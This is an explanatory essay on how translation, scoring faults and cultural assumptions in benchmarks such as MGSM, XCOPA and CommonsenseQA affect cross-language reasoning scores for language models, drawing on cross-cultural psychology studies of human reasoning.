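# Cultural assumptions in translated reasoning tests for language models

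## Translated reasoning tests and what a gap between languages can mean

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions in dozens of languages, but it is harder to establish whether they reason equally well in all of them. Researchers usually use a translated test, a set of questions written in one language, typically English, and translated into others with the same answers. Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* that the questions in such tests remain set in English-speaking contexts. Models have often scored lower on the translations than on the originals. A lower score in Swahili may mean that a model reasons less well in Swahili, but a mistranslated sentence or a faulty scoring script can also lower the score.

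### Two questions and their translations

In one problem from GSM8K, an English test of school arithmetic, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three for breakfast, uses four to bake muffins for her friends, and sells the rest at the farmers' market for $2 each. The task is to work out how much she makes per day, which is $18. *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (Shi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2022) includes a German version with the same answer. Janet keeps her name, still bakes muffins, and still sells her eggs for US dollars at the *Bauernmarkt*.

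The other example is a commonsense item. A girl found a bug in her cereal, and the model must choose whether, as a result, she poured milk in the bowl or lost her appetite. The expected answer is that she lost her appetite. In the Quechua version, from the eleven-language test XCOPA (Ponti, Glavaš and colleagues, 2020), the translator kept the word *cereal* in the Quechua sentence.

In both cases, the translator changed the words but kept the scene and the answer key, the list of answers that scorers accept as correct. The method is attractive because every language gets the same questions and the scores can be placed side by side.

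### How the four main tests work

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced OpenAI's GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 problems composed by hired writers. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. The test portion has 1,319 problems, according to the leaderboard site CodeSOTA. Other workers re-solved every problem, and the team repaired or discarded those where the answers conflicted. In a further check on a smaller sample, 1.7% of problems still produced disagreement. Scorers look only at the final number, so some solutions pass despite faulty steps, as Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge.

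MGSM is the multilingual version of GSM8K. Shi and colleagues paid professional translators, all native speakers of the target language, to translate the first 250 GSM8K test problems into Bengali, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Telugu and Thai. The translators signed a declaration that they would not use machine translation, and another translator checked a random sample. Answers stayed in Arabic numerals in every language.

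The cereal item comes from COPA, the Choice of Plausible Alternatives. Each question has a premise and two alternatives, and the test-taker picks the likelier cause or result. For example, if the premise is that a man broke his toe, the likelier cause is that he dropped a hammer on his foot, not that he got a hole in his sock. COPA has 1,000 questions, half for development and half for testing, according to Gordon's *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)*. Gordon, Kozareva and Roemmele (2012) report in *SemEval-2012 Task 7* that two raters disagreed on only 26 of them, which the writers replaced. People answer about 99% of the questions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

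*PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019) also offers two choices but deals with physical know-how. Workers looked at pages from Instructables, a website of do-it-yourself projects, and wrote a goal, a solution that works and a similar one that fails. For example, if the goal is to find something small on a carpet, the working solution is to cover the end of the vacuum cleaner with a hair net, and the failing one is to cover it with a solid seal. PIQA has about 16,000 items for training, 2,000 for development and 3,000 for the test. People scored 94.9% and the best model of 2019 scored 77.1%.

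COPA and PIQA both used agreement among raters to screen their questions. Ponti and colleagues note that American English speakers wrote the COPA scenarios. If raters share the writers' background, they will agree on questions whose answers depend on it, and those questions will pass the screening. High agreement is therefore good evidence that the answer key holds for people like the raters, but much weaker evidence that it holds for anyone else.

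Because the two tests have different formats, a model that understands nothing of a language will score near zero on MGSM and near 50% on COPA, so a ten-point drop does not mean the same thing on both.

### The 2022 result and the scores since

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model gets right. Here, the gap between languages is a model's accuracy in English minus its accuracy on the same questions in the other language. With 250 questions, each one changes accuracy by 0.4 percentage points.

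Shi and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM-540B. When asked for the answer straight away, PaLM averaged 18.6% across the eleven languages, including English. They then used chain-of-thought prompting, which means showing the model worked examples so that it writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. PaLM's average rose to 48.1% when the steps were in the language of the question. The highest average, 55.0%, came when Google Translate first translated each question into English.

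The averages hide large differences between languages. When PaLM reasoned in the question's own language, it scored 62.4% in English and 35.2% in Swahili, a gap of 27.2 points or 68 questions. English made up 78% of PaLM's training text and Swahili 0.005%, but the quantity of text does not explain the ordering of the languages, at least for this model. Shi and colleagues counted a language as high-resource if it made up more than 0.1% of the training text and as underrepresented, or low-resource, if it made up less. The four low-resource languages averaged 44.9%, only three points below the average for the six high-resource languages other than English, and French, with 3.3% of the text, scored lower than Thai, with 0.04%. Shi and colleagues concluded that PaLM could transfer much of its reasoning from high-resource languages to low-resource ones.

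These scores are now out of date. Vals AI, a testing company, has stopped running MGSM on new models because the results bunch together at the top (*MGSM*, 2026). In its final table, from January 2026, 42 of 75 models score above 90% and the best reaches 95.20%. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) found in *Mind the Gap... or Not?* that the strongest models have almost no gap left between languages on a corrected edition of MGSM. Some smaller models still have one. For example, Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, scored 97.2% in English and 85.2% in Swahili.

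Even an accurately measured gap is hard to compare between models. *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from MMLU-ProX-Lite, a multiple-choice test in 29 languages. The smallest Gemma 3 model has a gap of 2.7 points and the largest has a gap of 6.4. The smallest model gets so little right in English that its score has little room to fall in other languages, so its smaller gap doesn't show that it is better at carrying its abilities across languages.

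They instead ask the model every question ten times in each language and record how often it succeeds. They then fit a straight line, forced through zero, that predicts success in the other languages from success in English. The slope is the score, and a slope of 1 (or 100%) would mean that everything the model can do in English carries over. The small model scores 58.4% and the large one 77.2%, which reverses their ranking.

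### What can produce a gap

Test validity is the degree to which evidence supports the interpretation that someone puts on a score. It belongs to the interpretation more than to the test. "This model got 88 of 250 Swahili questions right" needs little defence. "This model reasons worse in Swahili" needs a good deal, because at least six things can lower the Swahili score:

- A wrong translation turns the question into a different question. In the German MGSM, Peter and colleagues found, an item about girls who are *not* in the Girl Scouts had lost its "not". A model that correctly solves the German sentence gets no credit.
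- A scoring fault throws away a right answer. French convention allows 2.000 for two thousand. A widely used script treats the dot as a decimal point, strips the zeros and records the answer as 2.
- An understanding failure is a wrong answer that becomes right once the model has the question's meaning in English. GPT-3, writing its steps in English, solved 5.6% of the Telugu problems, and 42.8% after Google Translate had put them into English. (Its Telugu prompt had room for only one worked example, which may account for some of the difference.)
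- Missing cultural knowledge leaves the model without a fact it needs. Another GSM8K problem has Beth share out four batches of two dozen cookies among 16 people, and nobody can solve it without knowing that a dozen is twelve.
- An answer key may not hold locally. The age at which children start preschool depends on the country. If a question leaves the country out and the key contains the American age, a model that gives the correct local age loses the point.
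- Weaker reasoning is what remains when the model has understood a sound question, has the facts, and still goes wrong in the steps.

Only the last of these is a failure of reasoning, which *The Multilingual Mind* (Ghosh, Datta and colleagues, 2025) defines as drawing logical conclusions from available information. Some of the others still matter to users, since someone who asks for help in Telugu is badly served by a model that doesn't understand the request. But the remedies differ (better translators, better scripts, more Telugu text), and a developer cannot determine which one is needed from a single percentage.

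Testing only in English would not give a clean measure of reasoning either. Cobbe and colleagues say the main difficulty of GSM8K lies in interpreting the question properly and working through the steps, and that some items need basic background knowledge. So English scores also combine reasoning with comprehension and background knowledge, and translation changes how much each contributes.

The preschool example points to a deeper problem with translated tests. Ghosh and colleagues want a model that reasons in many languages to, among other things, be consistent, reaching equivalent conclusions from equivalent premises in every language, and adapt its conclusions to each language's cultural context. These requirements conflict when the answer depends on local custom, though not in the problem about Janet's eggs. When they conflict, a test with one answer key for all languages can reward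 only consistency.

### The four-cell grid

To separate the effect of a question's language from that of its cultural content, one has to vary them independently. Ying and colleagues, for example, ask at what age children start preschool in the United States and in China, and put each question in both English and Chinese. Their questions are about everyday facts, so the right answer changes with the country. In a reasoning test, the aim is to keep the answer the same. Localisation means swapping names, places, goods, money or customs for local ones while keeping the structure of the problem. A Kenyan writer might replace the girl's cereal with *uji*, a thin porridge. The bug still spoils her appetite, so the answer doesn't change. Writing both the cereal and *uji* items in both languages gives four versions.

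| | In English | In Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| US setting | Original: a bug in the cereal | Translation: a bug in the cereal |
| Kenyan setting | English localisation: a bug in the *uji* | Swahili localisation: a bug in the *uji* |

Moving along the top row, from original to translation, changes only the language. This is the comparison used in MGSM. Both versions contain the same American content, so a fact the model does not know will lower its score in English too and will not create a gap. Cultural content can widen the gap only if it interacts with the language, for instance if the model can recall what breakfast cereal is when it reads English but not when it reads Swahili.

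The bottom row lets researchers check whether the language gap depends on the setting. Suppose a model scores 95% on the originals and 85% on the translations, then 91% on the English localisations and 89% on the Swahili ones. The language gap is 10 points in the American setting but 2 in the Kenyan setting, so 8 points arise only when Swahili is combined with American content. A researcher with only the top row would have attributed all 10 points to Swahili. If the gap had been 10 points in both rows, the setting would not have contributed to it.

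The original and the English localisation in the left-hand column differ only in setting. No translation is involved, so mistranslation and poor Swahili can't explain a drop in accuracy between them. If accuracy does drop, the new names, goods or customs are responsible, unless the rewriter accidentally made the problem harder.

In practice, neither language nor cultural content can be changed entirely on its own. *Culture is Everywhere* (2025) argues that language itself carries culture, in its forms and its norms of use, which makes it difficult to single out cultural knowledge as the reason for a difference in scores. That seems right as far as it goes. A Swahili sentence about cereal is an odder thing to say than the English one, even when the translation is perfect. Still, the grid narrows down the explanations a good deal, and a difference between two cells is easier to interpret when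 they differ in language or cultural content than when they differ in both.

In native tests, such as the recent Global PIQA, speakers of each language write their own questions from scratch. These tests resemble the bottom right-hand cell of the grid in language and setting, but they fall outside it because they are non-parallel, meaning that the questions differ between languages. Comparing an English original with a native Swahili test therefore changes the language, the setting, the questions, the writers and very likely the difficulty. If a model scores 90% on the English test and 75% on the Swahili one, the gap may exist only because the Swahili questions are harder.

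## How cultural assumptions enter a test question

A cultural reference in a test question matters if the test-taker needs to understand it to reach the answer, or if people elsewhere would reach a different answer. A question can mention American cereal, for example, without testing knowledge of America.

### Three ways a question can depend on culture

An incidental detail is a cultural reference that the solution does not depend on. In one COPA item, some friends decide to share a hamburger, and the model must choose whether they cut it in half or order fries with it. Someone who has never seen a hamburger can still work out that people who share a thing divide it. A model that gets this wrong is more likely to have misread the sentence or drawn a bad inference than to have failed because it lacked knowledge of American food. However, an unfamiliar incidental detail, such as a currency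 or kinship term, can also cause errors.

Annotators for *Global PIQA* (2025) marked 40.8% of the examples in its full native-written collection as culturally specific. Many of those examples can be answered without knowing the object or tradition they mention, because the rest of the text provides enough information. Counting cultural references therefore overstates how much cultural knowledge a test requires.

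Needed knowledge is a cultural fact required to answer a question. In another COPA item, a judge pounds a gavel, and the model must decide whether the more likely cause is that the courtroom broke into uproar or that the jury announced its verdict. Choosing correctly requires knowing that American judges bang a small hammer to restore order, which the question doesn't explain. A wrong answer suggests that the model lacks this fact or can't retrieve it in the language of the question, but it is little evidence of how well the model reasons about causes. A tester could check whether the missing fact caused the error by adding a sentence about gavels and asking again.

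An answer-changing assumption is a norm that makes different answers right in different places. Acquaye, An and Rudinger (2024), in *Susu Box or Piggy Bank*, asked people in Ghana and the United States about places to keep saved coins. Ghanaians rated a susu box, a local kind of savings box, highest, while Americans rated a piggy bank highest. If the question names no country and the answer key has "susu box", a model that answers "piggy bank" has shown only that it follows an American habit. If the question instead mentions pesewas, which are Ghanaian coins, it requires knowledge of the Ghanaian habit, and the same answer shows that the model either lacks that knowledge or missed the hint.

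Sorting real questions this way takes judgement. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, had annotators record whether each exam or quiz question requires cultural, regional or dialect knowledge, or none of these, and whether it is culturally sensitive overall. Their labels describe what a test-taker must know, so they don't identify questions whose answer would change elsewhere. The share of culturally sensitive questions is 27.8% in GlobalMMLU, a multilingual edition of an English exam-question test, and 97.8% in SwedishFacts, a test about Swedish people and events. The three annotators for each question all agreed on 91% of the Estonian questions but only 65% of the Norwegian ones.

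OpenAI's GPT-5.2, given the same task, found 96.2% of the culturally sensitive questions in the native tests but only 61.7% of those in a sample from GlobalMMLU. People labelled the two sets under slightly different rules, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Thellmann and colleagues attribute many of the misses to implicit cues in the English questions, such as an unstated American setting.

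### Whose common sense the crowd supplies

Many commonsense tests are crowdsourced, meaning that researchers pay people online to write short items. Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) collected the 12,247 English questions in *CommonsenseQA* this way. They started from ConceptNet, a public database of relations between everyday concepts, and took one concept and three others that share the same relation to it. For example, a river is a place to find a waterfall, a bridge or a valley. A worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, then wrote three questions about rivers, so that each of these was the only right answer to one question, and added two more wrong options to each. Two other workers answered each question, and the researchers kept it if at least one of them chose the expected answer.

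Local assumptions can enter a test before anyone writes a question. ConceptNet grew out of Open Mind Common Sense, a project in which volunteers typed in facts that seemed obvious to them. Anacleto, Lieberman and colleagues, in *Can Common Sense uncover cultural differences in computer applications?*, compared the project's collections from Brazil, Mexico and the United States. American contributors put lunch between noon and two o'clock, and Mexican contributors between two and four. Breakfast was bread in the Brazilian collection, tamales or eggs with hot sauce in the Mexican one, and pancakes or bagels in the American one. These are volunteers' statements, not a survey of what people eat, but the CommonsenseQA workers also received a database of such statements as raw material.

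Of the 122 people who contributed questions, ten wrote more than 85% of them. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, trace about 70% to five people. They trained BERT, an early language model, to identify which of the five had written a question, using only the question itself. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was between 0.76 and 0.91 for each writer. In another experiment, they first trained BERT without any of one writer's questions and tested it on those, then moved 10% to 30% of them into the training set. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points, so the model had done worse at first because it lacked examples of that person's writing, not because the questions were especially hard. These results concern wording rather than nationality, but they show how much of a large "common sense" test can come from a handful of people,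 whose customs will enter it along with their phrasing.

The checking step also does little to filter out such customs, since a question needs only one other worker to agree with it. One question that passed asks where you may be if you're buying pork chops at a corner shop. The correct answer is listed as Iowa, and "town" counts as wrong. ConceptNet had supplied "Iowa" as an answer, and the worker had to write a question around it. People in Jakarta have no reason to prefer Iowa to a town, and people in Boston may not either. Another question asks in what geographic area a lizard is likely to be, and the listed answer is west Texas.

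Putri, Haznitrama and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM Generate Culturally Relevant Commonsense QA Data?*, argue that the workers' backgrounds made many of the questions common sense only in Western culture. For instance, snow and winter sports come up often, but Indonesia is tropical. When they adapted the test for Indonesia, they selected about 2,000 of the roughly 12,000 questions for rewriting. They flagged every question that contained a personal name or place, as well as those built on a concept that a language model judged irrelevant to Indonesia, so the count does not estimate how many answers would change.

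Some answer keys are doubtful even before a test is used in another country. In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024) sampled 250 questions from CommonsenseQA and Social IQa, a crowdsourced test about people's feelings and motives. Raters based in the United States scored the plausibility of each option without seeing the others. In 22.4% of the questions, the option in the key did not get the highest score. One of these asks how Ash feels after retaking a failed test and redeeming themselves. The raters favoured "proud", but the key has a different answer. Ambiguity and badly fitting options were the most common faults. So when an Indonesian reader rejects a key, that alone doesn't show a cultural difference; one would need to know how many Americans reject it too.

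In the same experiment, when the raters saw all the options side by side, their majority choice matched the key more than 87% of the time. Some of the doubt had disappeared simply because they had to choose, so checking a key by asking people to pick the best option can hide doubt about it.

### How XCOPA was made

XCOPA translated COPA and put it through such a check. Ponti and colleagues began by choosing eleven languages from eleven families, among them Estonian, Tamil, Haitian Creole and Quechua. Languages with plenty of digital text tend to belong to a few families, which makes it easier for a model to carry over what it has learnt from one to another, so a test limited to them would make the model look better than it is. One index of the selection's variety divides the number of families by the number of languages. XCOPA scores 1, the maximum, and XNLI, an earlier multilingual test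 of inference between sentences, scores 0.5. Another index takes 103 grammatical features and measures how evenly the languages split between having and lacking each one, using entropy, which is zero if all the languages are alike and highest if half of them have the feature. XCOPA's average of 0.41 ties with the best of five other multilingual tests. These indices measure only the variety of the languages, and XCOPA still uses the scenes from COPA.

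One translator then handled each language. Trials with crowdsourced translation had produced poor results. The translators were all native speakers, fluent in English, with at least an undergraduate education. For each of 600 items, the translator read the English, decided which alternative was right, and then translated the premise and both alternatives so that the same one stayed right. The work took 12 to 20 hours per language, or one to two minutes per item.

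Some things had no equivalent in the target language. Ponti and colleagues list objects such as bowling balls, social rules such as those behind parking meters, institutions such as mortgages and lobbyists, and idioms such as putting a caller on hold. The written guidelines gave translators three options, in order of preference:

- Use a loanword, if the general population understands it.
- Describe the thing, so that a peach becomes "a juicy fruit".
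- Substitute something more familiar that can play the same part in the story, such as a santol, a Southeast Asian fruit, for the peach.

XCOPA's translators used loanwords, descriptions and substitutions for some English terms. In Tamil, "bowling ball" was spelled phonetically, while "faucet" became "pipe" in both Tamil and Haitian Creole. A loanword keeps the American object, a description keeps only the properties the translator thought relevant, and a substitution adapts the question slightly to the local setting. Translation therefore shifts the setting a little in some XCOPA items, and which items those are depends on the language.

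The translators' own answers provided a check on the answer key. The majority choice of the eleven translators matched the English key on all 100 validation items, and individual translators matched it on 96% (Mandarin) to 100% (Tamil) of them. On the 500 test items, agreement with the majority ranged from 94.8% for the Quechua translator to 100% for the Indonesian translator. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.911 on the test items.

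At least one translator dissented on 16 of the validation items. Ponti and colleagues judged 14 of these to be ambiguous for anyone. For example, a detective who reveals an anomaly in a case might then finalise a theory or scrap it. The translator's background explained the dissent on the other two items, including the one about the gavel.

Agreement this high is good evidence that the answer key is more than its American writers' private opinion, since educated people from eleven language communities can nearly always tell which alternative it favours. But the translators may share too much of the writers' background. They labelled the English sentences, and people fluent in English probably know more about American courtrooms than most of their neighbours do. Italian is the only language in which other native speakers labelled the translated sentences. These four speakers agreed with one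 another about as closely as the translators had (0.917 on the test items).

Offering only two answers can also hide the one a speaker finds most natural. A Thai speaker may think the girl who found a bug in her cereal is more likely to have lost her appetite than to have poured milk, but still think the natural thing is to pick the bug out, which isn't an option. When a translator disagreed with the majority, the final key follows the majority, with a tag marking the dispute. The Quechua translator disagreed on 26 test items. If any of those disagreements reflected a local custom rather than an ambiguous sentence, the key counts the local answer as wrong.

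### Ghana and the United States in one language

Researchers have to let people write their own answers to find the ones that a two-way choice leaves out. Acquaye and colleagues did this for AMAMMERE, an English-language test named after the Akan word for "culture". Acquaye, who is Ghanaian, picked 200 questions from CommonsenseQA, Social IQa and PIQA, expecting Ghanaians to disagree with the answer key. The team wrote a Ghanaian and an American version of each question, using markers such as the phrase "in Ghana", a local name, or pesewas instead of pennies. A third version didn't specify a country.

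Ordinary crowdsourcing platforms were hard to use in Ghana, so the team recruited volunteers through social media and email, 140 Ghanaians and 101 Americans in all. The work went through three rounds of surveys:

1. Volunteers read their own country's version and wrote a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. Their comments led to 25 further questions, for a total of 225.
2. Volunteers in each country rated the collected answers from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The team took the best-rated and worst-rated answers from each country, which gave four options per question.
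3. Between four and seven volunteers per country chose the best of the four. The team dropped 50 questions on which the volunteers' choice did not bear out the earlier ratings, with at least three quarters of them having to agree.

The remaining 175 questions, in three versions each, make up the 525 in the test.

The two countries' preferred answers differ on all 175 questions only because the team built the test that way. Acquaye chose questions that looked likely to divide people. If the two countries' best-rated answers were similar, the team moved down the list until it found a contrast, so an answer that both countries favoured could be dropped. AMAMMERE therefore shows that well-known English tests contain assumptions that change the answer, and that people within each country agree on their own answer. It does not measure how common these assumptions are among the tens of thousands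 of questions in the source tests.

Acquaye and colleagues gave eight models the questions with all four options. The table shows how often, in per cent, five of the models chose each country's preferred answer.

| Model | No country indicated: Ghanaian answer | No country indicated: American answer | Ghanaian version: Ghanaian answer | American version: American answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 30 | 51 | 33 | 52 |
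| Gemma 7B | 28 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 60 | 48 | 65 |
| Llama 2 70B | 30 | 59 | 55 | 67 |
| Llama 3 70B | 23 | 69 | 60 | 77 |

When nothing indicated a country, all eight models favoured the American answers, and Llama 3 70B, the strongest model, favoured them most. The wording of the answers doesn't explain this, because when Llama 3 was given the four options without the question, it chose the Ghanaian and American answers equally often, at about 42% each.

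A local marker helped a lot, but Llama 3 still did 17 points worse on the Ghanaian version than on the American one. It chose the American answer there 33% of the time, and one of the two implausible options only 7% of the time. With the American options removed, it picked the right Ghanaian answer over the wrong one in 88% of cases. So it could usually identify a sensible Ghanaian answer, but often chose an American one when both were available.

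One item asks how Kojo can make Bronya feel more magical for his family. Bronya is Christmas, and the Ghanaian volunteers' answer was plenty of food, drinks and fun games. Five of seven models chose a decorated tree with presents. The two that matched the volunteers' answer, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, were among the smaller models, and Ghana did not appear in either explanation. Even a right answer on a single item is therefore weak evidence of cultural knowledge.

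Both versions are in English, as in the left-hand column of the four-cell grid, so language can't explain the 17-point difference. The size of the difference is specific to questions that Acquaye selected for disagreement and to models from 2024 or earlier, but the same kind of gap could affect a Swahili score and be mistaken for a language effect.

Even "Ghanaian" and "American" are coarse labels. The volunteers were mostly young, and many came from the Accra region and the American Northeast. In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) studied variation within one country by asking five people from each of five regions of India about everyday customs. They counted a region as having an answer if at least four of its five people agreed. All five regions had an answer to 132 of the questions, but the regions agreed with each other on only 52 of these, or 39.4%. For example,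 the usual gift for new parents is jewellery in the North, bangles in the South and clothes in the East and West. Five people are a small sample of a region, and the matching was strict ("silk" and "silk and cotton" counted as different answers), so actual agreement may well be higher.

Newer models also default to certain regions' answers. Madhusudan and colleagues tested eight, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on questions that offered answers from different regions without naming a region. The models chose the answers of Central and North India 30–40% more often than if they had chosen evenly among regions.

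## Reasoning from unfamiliar premises in tests of people

Decades before anyone tested a language model, psychologists had to explain why people scored low on imported reasoning tests. They could ask participants to justify their answers, so the experiment records often show why someone answered incorrectly.

### Luria's interviews in Central Asia

In *The Making of Mind*, the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria describes two expeditions in the early 1930s to villages and nomad camps in Uzbekistan and Kirghizia. Collective farms and schools were just arriving there, and he wanted to see whether people's thinking changed along with their work. His five groups ranged from illiterate villagers, through farm organisers who had taken short courses, to women at a teachers' school. The team talked with people at length in tea houses or around campfires before introducing test questions that resembled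 local riddles.

Some of the questions were syllogisms, in which a conclusion follows from two premises. In the best-known one, the interviewer said that all bears in the far north, where there is snow, are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there are. *On the Universality of Argumentative Reasoning* (Mercier, 2011) reports that fewer than 30% of the illiterate peasants concluded that the bears are white. Many said they had never been to the north and that the interviewer should ask someone who had.

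One 37-year-old villager replied that there are different sorts of bears and that he had only ever seen a black one. When pressed on what the interviewer's words implied, he reasoned about whose word to trust, saying that he would believe an old man who had seen a white bear but could not say himself because he had not seen one. A young Uzbek who was listening then said that, according to the interviewer's words, the bears must be white.

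Another syllogism was about cotton, a familiar crop. The interviewer said that cotton grows where it is hot and dry and that England is cold and damp, then asked whether cotton can grow in England. The most isolated villagers often refused to answer this one too, because they did not know England. When the interviewer asked them to answer only from what the words suggested, they reluctantly agreed that cotton could not grow there. They almost never agreed to draw a conclusion this way from the syllogism about bears.

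Luria concluded that these villagers reasoned very well about matters of direct concern to them but had not learned to use syllogisms to draw conclusions. They distrusted premises from outside their experience and did not take a statement about "all bears" to apply to every bear. People with some schooling gave the expected answers at once.

### Right answers without the premises

The Kpelle of Liberia responded in much the same way, even though the questions used familiar characters and a local man asked them. Cole and Scribner (1974) print several of the interviews in *Culture and Thought*. In one, an elder is told that Spider and Black Deer always eat together and that Spider is eating, and is then asked whether Black Deer is eating. He asks whether they were in the bush, and objects that he was not there. He finally says yes, because black deer spend their days eating leaves.

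In another, the town chief gets vexed if Flumo or Yakpalo drinks cane juice, and Yakpalo is drinking it. The elder answers that the chief is not vexed, because Flumo makes trouble when he drinks but Yakpalo just goes to sleep, and nobody gets vexed with a man for that. This conclusion contradicts the answer key but follows from the elder's own premises, whereas the first elder matched the key without using the premises. A scorer who saw only the answers would have credited the first elder with reasoning logically, when it was the second who had done so.

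Kpelle adults answered 33% of such problems correctly, but most of their correct answers were based on wrong reasons. Young adults in high school answered 90% correctly.

Scribner also asked people to repeat each problem. In one problem, a chief's brother gave him either a goat or a chicken, and did not give him a goat. One man, who had just heard the problem for the second time, left out the statement that there was no goat, which is needed to solve it. Cole and Scribner acknowledge that people may not have reasoned from the version they repeated. But if they did, some of them were answering a different question from the one they were scored on, much as a language model does when it misreads a sentence in Telugu.

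Scribner later sorted people's justifications into two kinds. An empirical justification appeals to experience, for example "I don't know the man in person". A theoretical one relies only on what the experimenter said, and often begins "if you say". Mercier reports that among the Vai of Liberia and Mayan villagers, fewer than 2% of the wrong answers came with a theoretical justification. Suppose, for example, that people gave 300 answers, 150 of them wrong and 90 with theoretical justifications. Fewer than three of those 90 would be wrong, so people who accepted the premises would be right at least 97% of the time.

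Mercier takes this as conclusive evidence that the reasoning itself was sound. The evidence is strong but not conclusive, because the people who accepted the premises chose to do so and may have been the ones who found such problems easiest. To rule that out, an experimenter has to get the others to accept the premises too.

### Make-believe, schooling and familiar objects

In *Reasoning From Unfamiliar Premises*, Dias, Roazzi and Harris (2005) tested illiterate adults who had never attended school and adults with limited schooling. Each problem included a premise that was either unknown to them or contradicted everyday experience. With minimal prompting, both groups relied on what they already knew. When asked to think of the premises as describing a distant planet, both groups reasoned accurately and justified their answers from the premises. The prompt may have worked because no one could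 be shown to be wrong about an imaginary planet.

Even with the prompt, the adults with some schooling still did better than those with none, as Burnett and Medin (2008) point out in *Reasoning Across Cultures*. They infer that schooling is not necessary for reasoning from unfamiliar premises, but that schooling, or something that goes with it, makes people more ready to do so. However, Dias, Roazzi and colleagues (2005) report in *Logical reasoning and fantasy contexts* that, among five-year-olds in England and Brazil, make-believe eliminated the difference between children in school and children who had never been.

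Schooling usually brings literacy with it, so either could explain better performance on reasoning tasks. The two could be studied separately among the Vai, because 20 to 25% of Vai men could read and write a script that people learnt from one another outside school. Scribner and Cole (1978), in *Literacy without Schooling*, tested more than 700 adults. Performance on reasoning and sorting tasks rose with years of schooling, but those who could read only the Vai script did no better than those who could not read. This is evidence against literacy in general as the cause, but it leaves open whether the kind of reading that schools teach matters, since hardly anyone attends school without learning to read.

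Unfamiliar equipment can also lower scores. Cole and Scribner report an experiment in which people learnt that pressing a button on one panel of a metal box produced a marble, and separately that putting a marble into the centre panel produced candy. They then had to combine the two steps. Only 8% of unschooled Kpelle adults did so unprompted, about the same percentage as American kindergarten children. Many of the adults seemed afraid of the box.

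The researchers then built a version from familiar things, in which a matchbox held a key and the key opened a locked box with candy inside. This time 70 to 80% solved it. But the new version also supplied half of the solution, since everyone who knows about keys already knows that they open locks. The result therefore doesn't prove that unfamiliarity had been the obstacle.

A further experiment with Kpelle and American children mixed the two versions. When children took a key from a matchbox and dropped it into the metal box, they did well. When they got the key from the metal box and used it on the lock, they did no better than with the original equipment. Knowing about locks therefore didn't explain the improvement. The children had trouble getting started on the metal box, but could link the two steps once they were past that. Likewise, if someone swaps the goods in a word problem and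 scores rise, the new version is easier, but the scores alone can't be used to tell which change made it easier.

### Arithmetic in the street and on paper

Nunes, Carraher and Schliemann (1985), in *Mathematics in the streets and in schools*, tested five street vendors aged 9 to 15 in Recife, Brazil, on the same arithmetic in different settings. The researchers first acted as customers, asking what several items would cost or how much change was due, and the children answered 98.2% of these questions correctly. Later, each child took a formal test, with pencil and paper, that used numbers and operations from his or her own sales. The children solved 73.7% of the word problems and 36.8% of the problems given as plain calculations.

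One 12-year-old sold coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each. Asked for the price of four, the child started from 105 for three, added 30 and then 5, and correctly got 140. On paper, the same child worked out 35 × 4 by the school method, but added the carried 2 to the 3 before multiplying instead of after, and wrote 200.

The study tested only five children, but each one took every version, so differences between children can't explain the result. Practice can't explain it either, because the formal test came second. The children did worse on the story problems than at the stall even though both involved goods and prices, so familiar goods alone were not enough. The children also needed to be free to use their own method, or to have a reason to notice when an answer was absurd.

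Unfamiliar problems can also put schoolchildren at a disadvantage. Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared children who worked in markets with 471 pupils at nearby schools who had never sold anything (*Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*). The pupils were more accurate on simple abstract sums, but only 1% of them could solve a market problem that more than a third of the working children solved. *The Untapped Math Skills of Working Children in India* reports that many of the working children could also handle hypothetical sales of goods they did not sell, so memorised prices don't explain their success. Which group appeared better at arithmetic depended on the format of the test.

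### Different styles or a common ability

Nisbett, Peng, Choi and Norenzayan argued in 2001 that educated people reason in qualitatively different ways depending on their culture. On their account, East Asians tend towards "holistic" thinking, which relies on experience and on relations between things, while Westerners tend towards "analytic" thinking, which separates a problem's structure from its content and avoids contradiction. Nisbett suggests in Science News' *Cultures of Reason* that many mental processes psychologists regard as basic may be malleable.

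Some of the best evidence comes from an experiment by Peng and Nisbett in which Chinese and American participants rated conflicting research claims. One was that young adults who feel close to their families have more satisfying social lives, and the other was that adolescents with weaker family ties are more mature. Americans who saw both claims rated the stronger one even higher than Americans who saw it alone. Chinese participants who saw both rated the weaker one higher than those who saw it alone, which made their ratings of the two claims equal. In another experiment, participants proposed solutions to a family or school conflict, and more than twice as many Chinese as American participants took both sides into account.

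Mercier expects reasoning to be universal because he thinks it evolved to help people persuade others and judge whether to be persuaded. He replies that the tasks also measured other things, such as interest in the topic. People who care little about a topic may judge two psychologists equally credible and rate their claims equally. In preliminary work by his group, changing how interesting the topics were made Western participants respond in the "Chinese" way and Chinese participants in the "Western" way. His evidence for universal reasoning includes Kpelle villagers, who argued skilfully in court and, when working in groups, had no trouble with syllogisms that individuals had failed to solve. On his University of Neuchâtel profile, he writes that discussion also improved Japanese participants' answers to logical problems.

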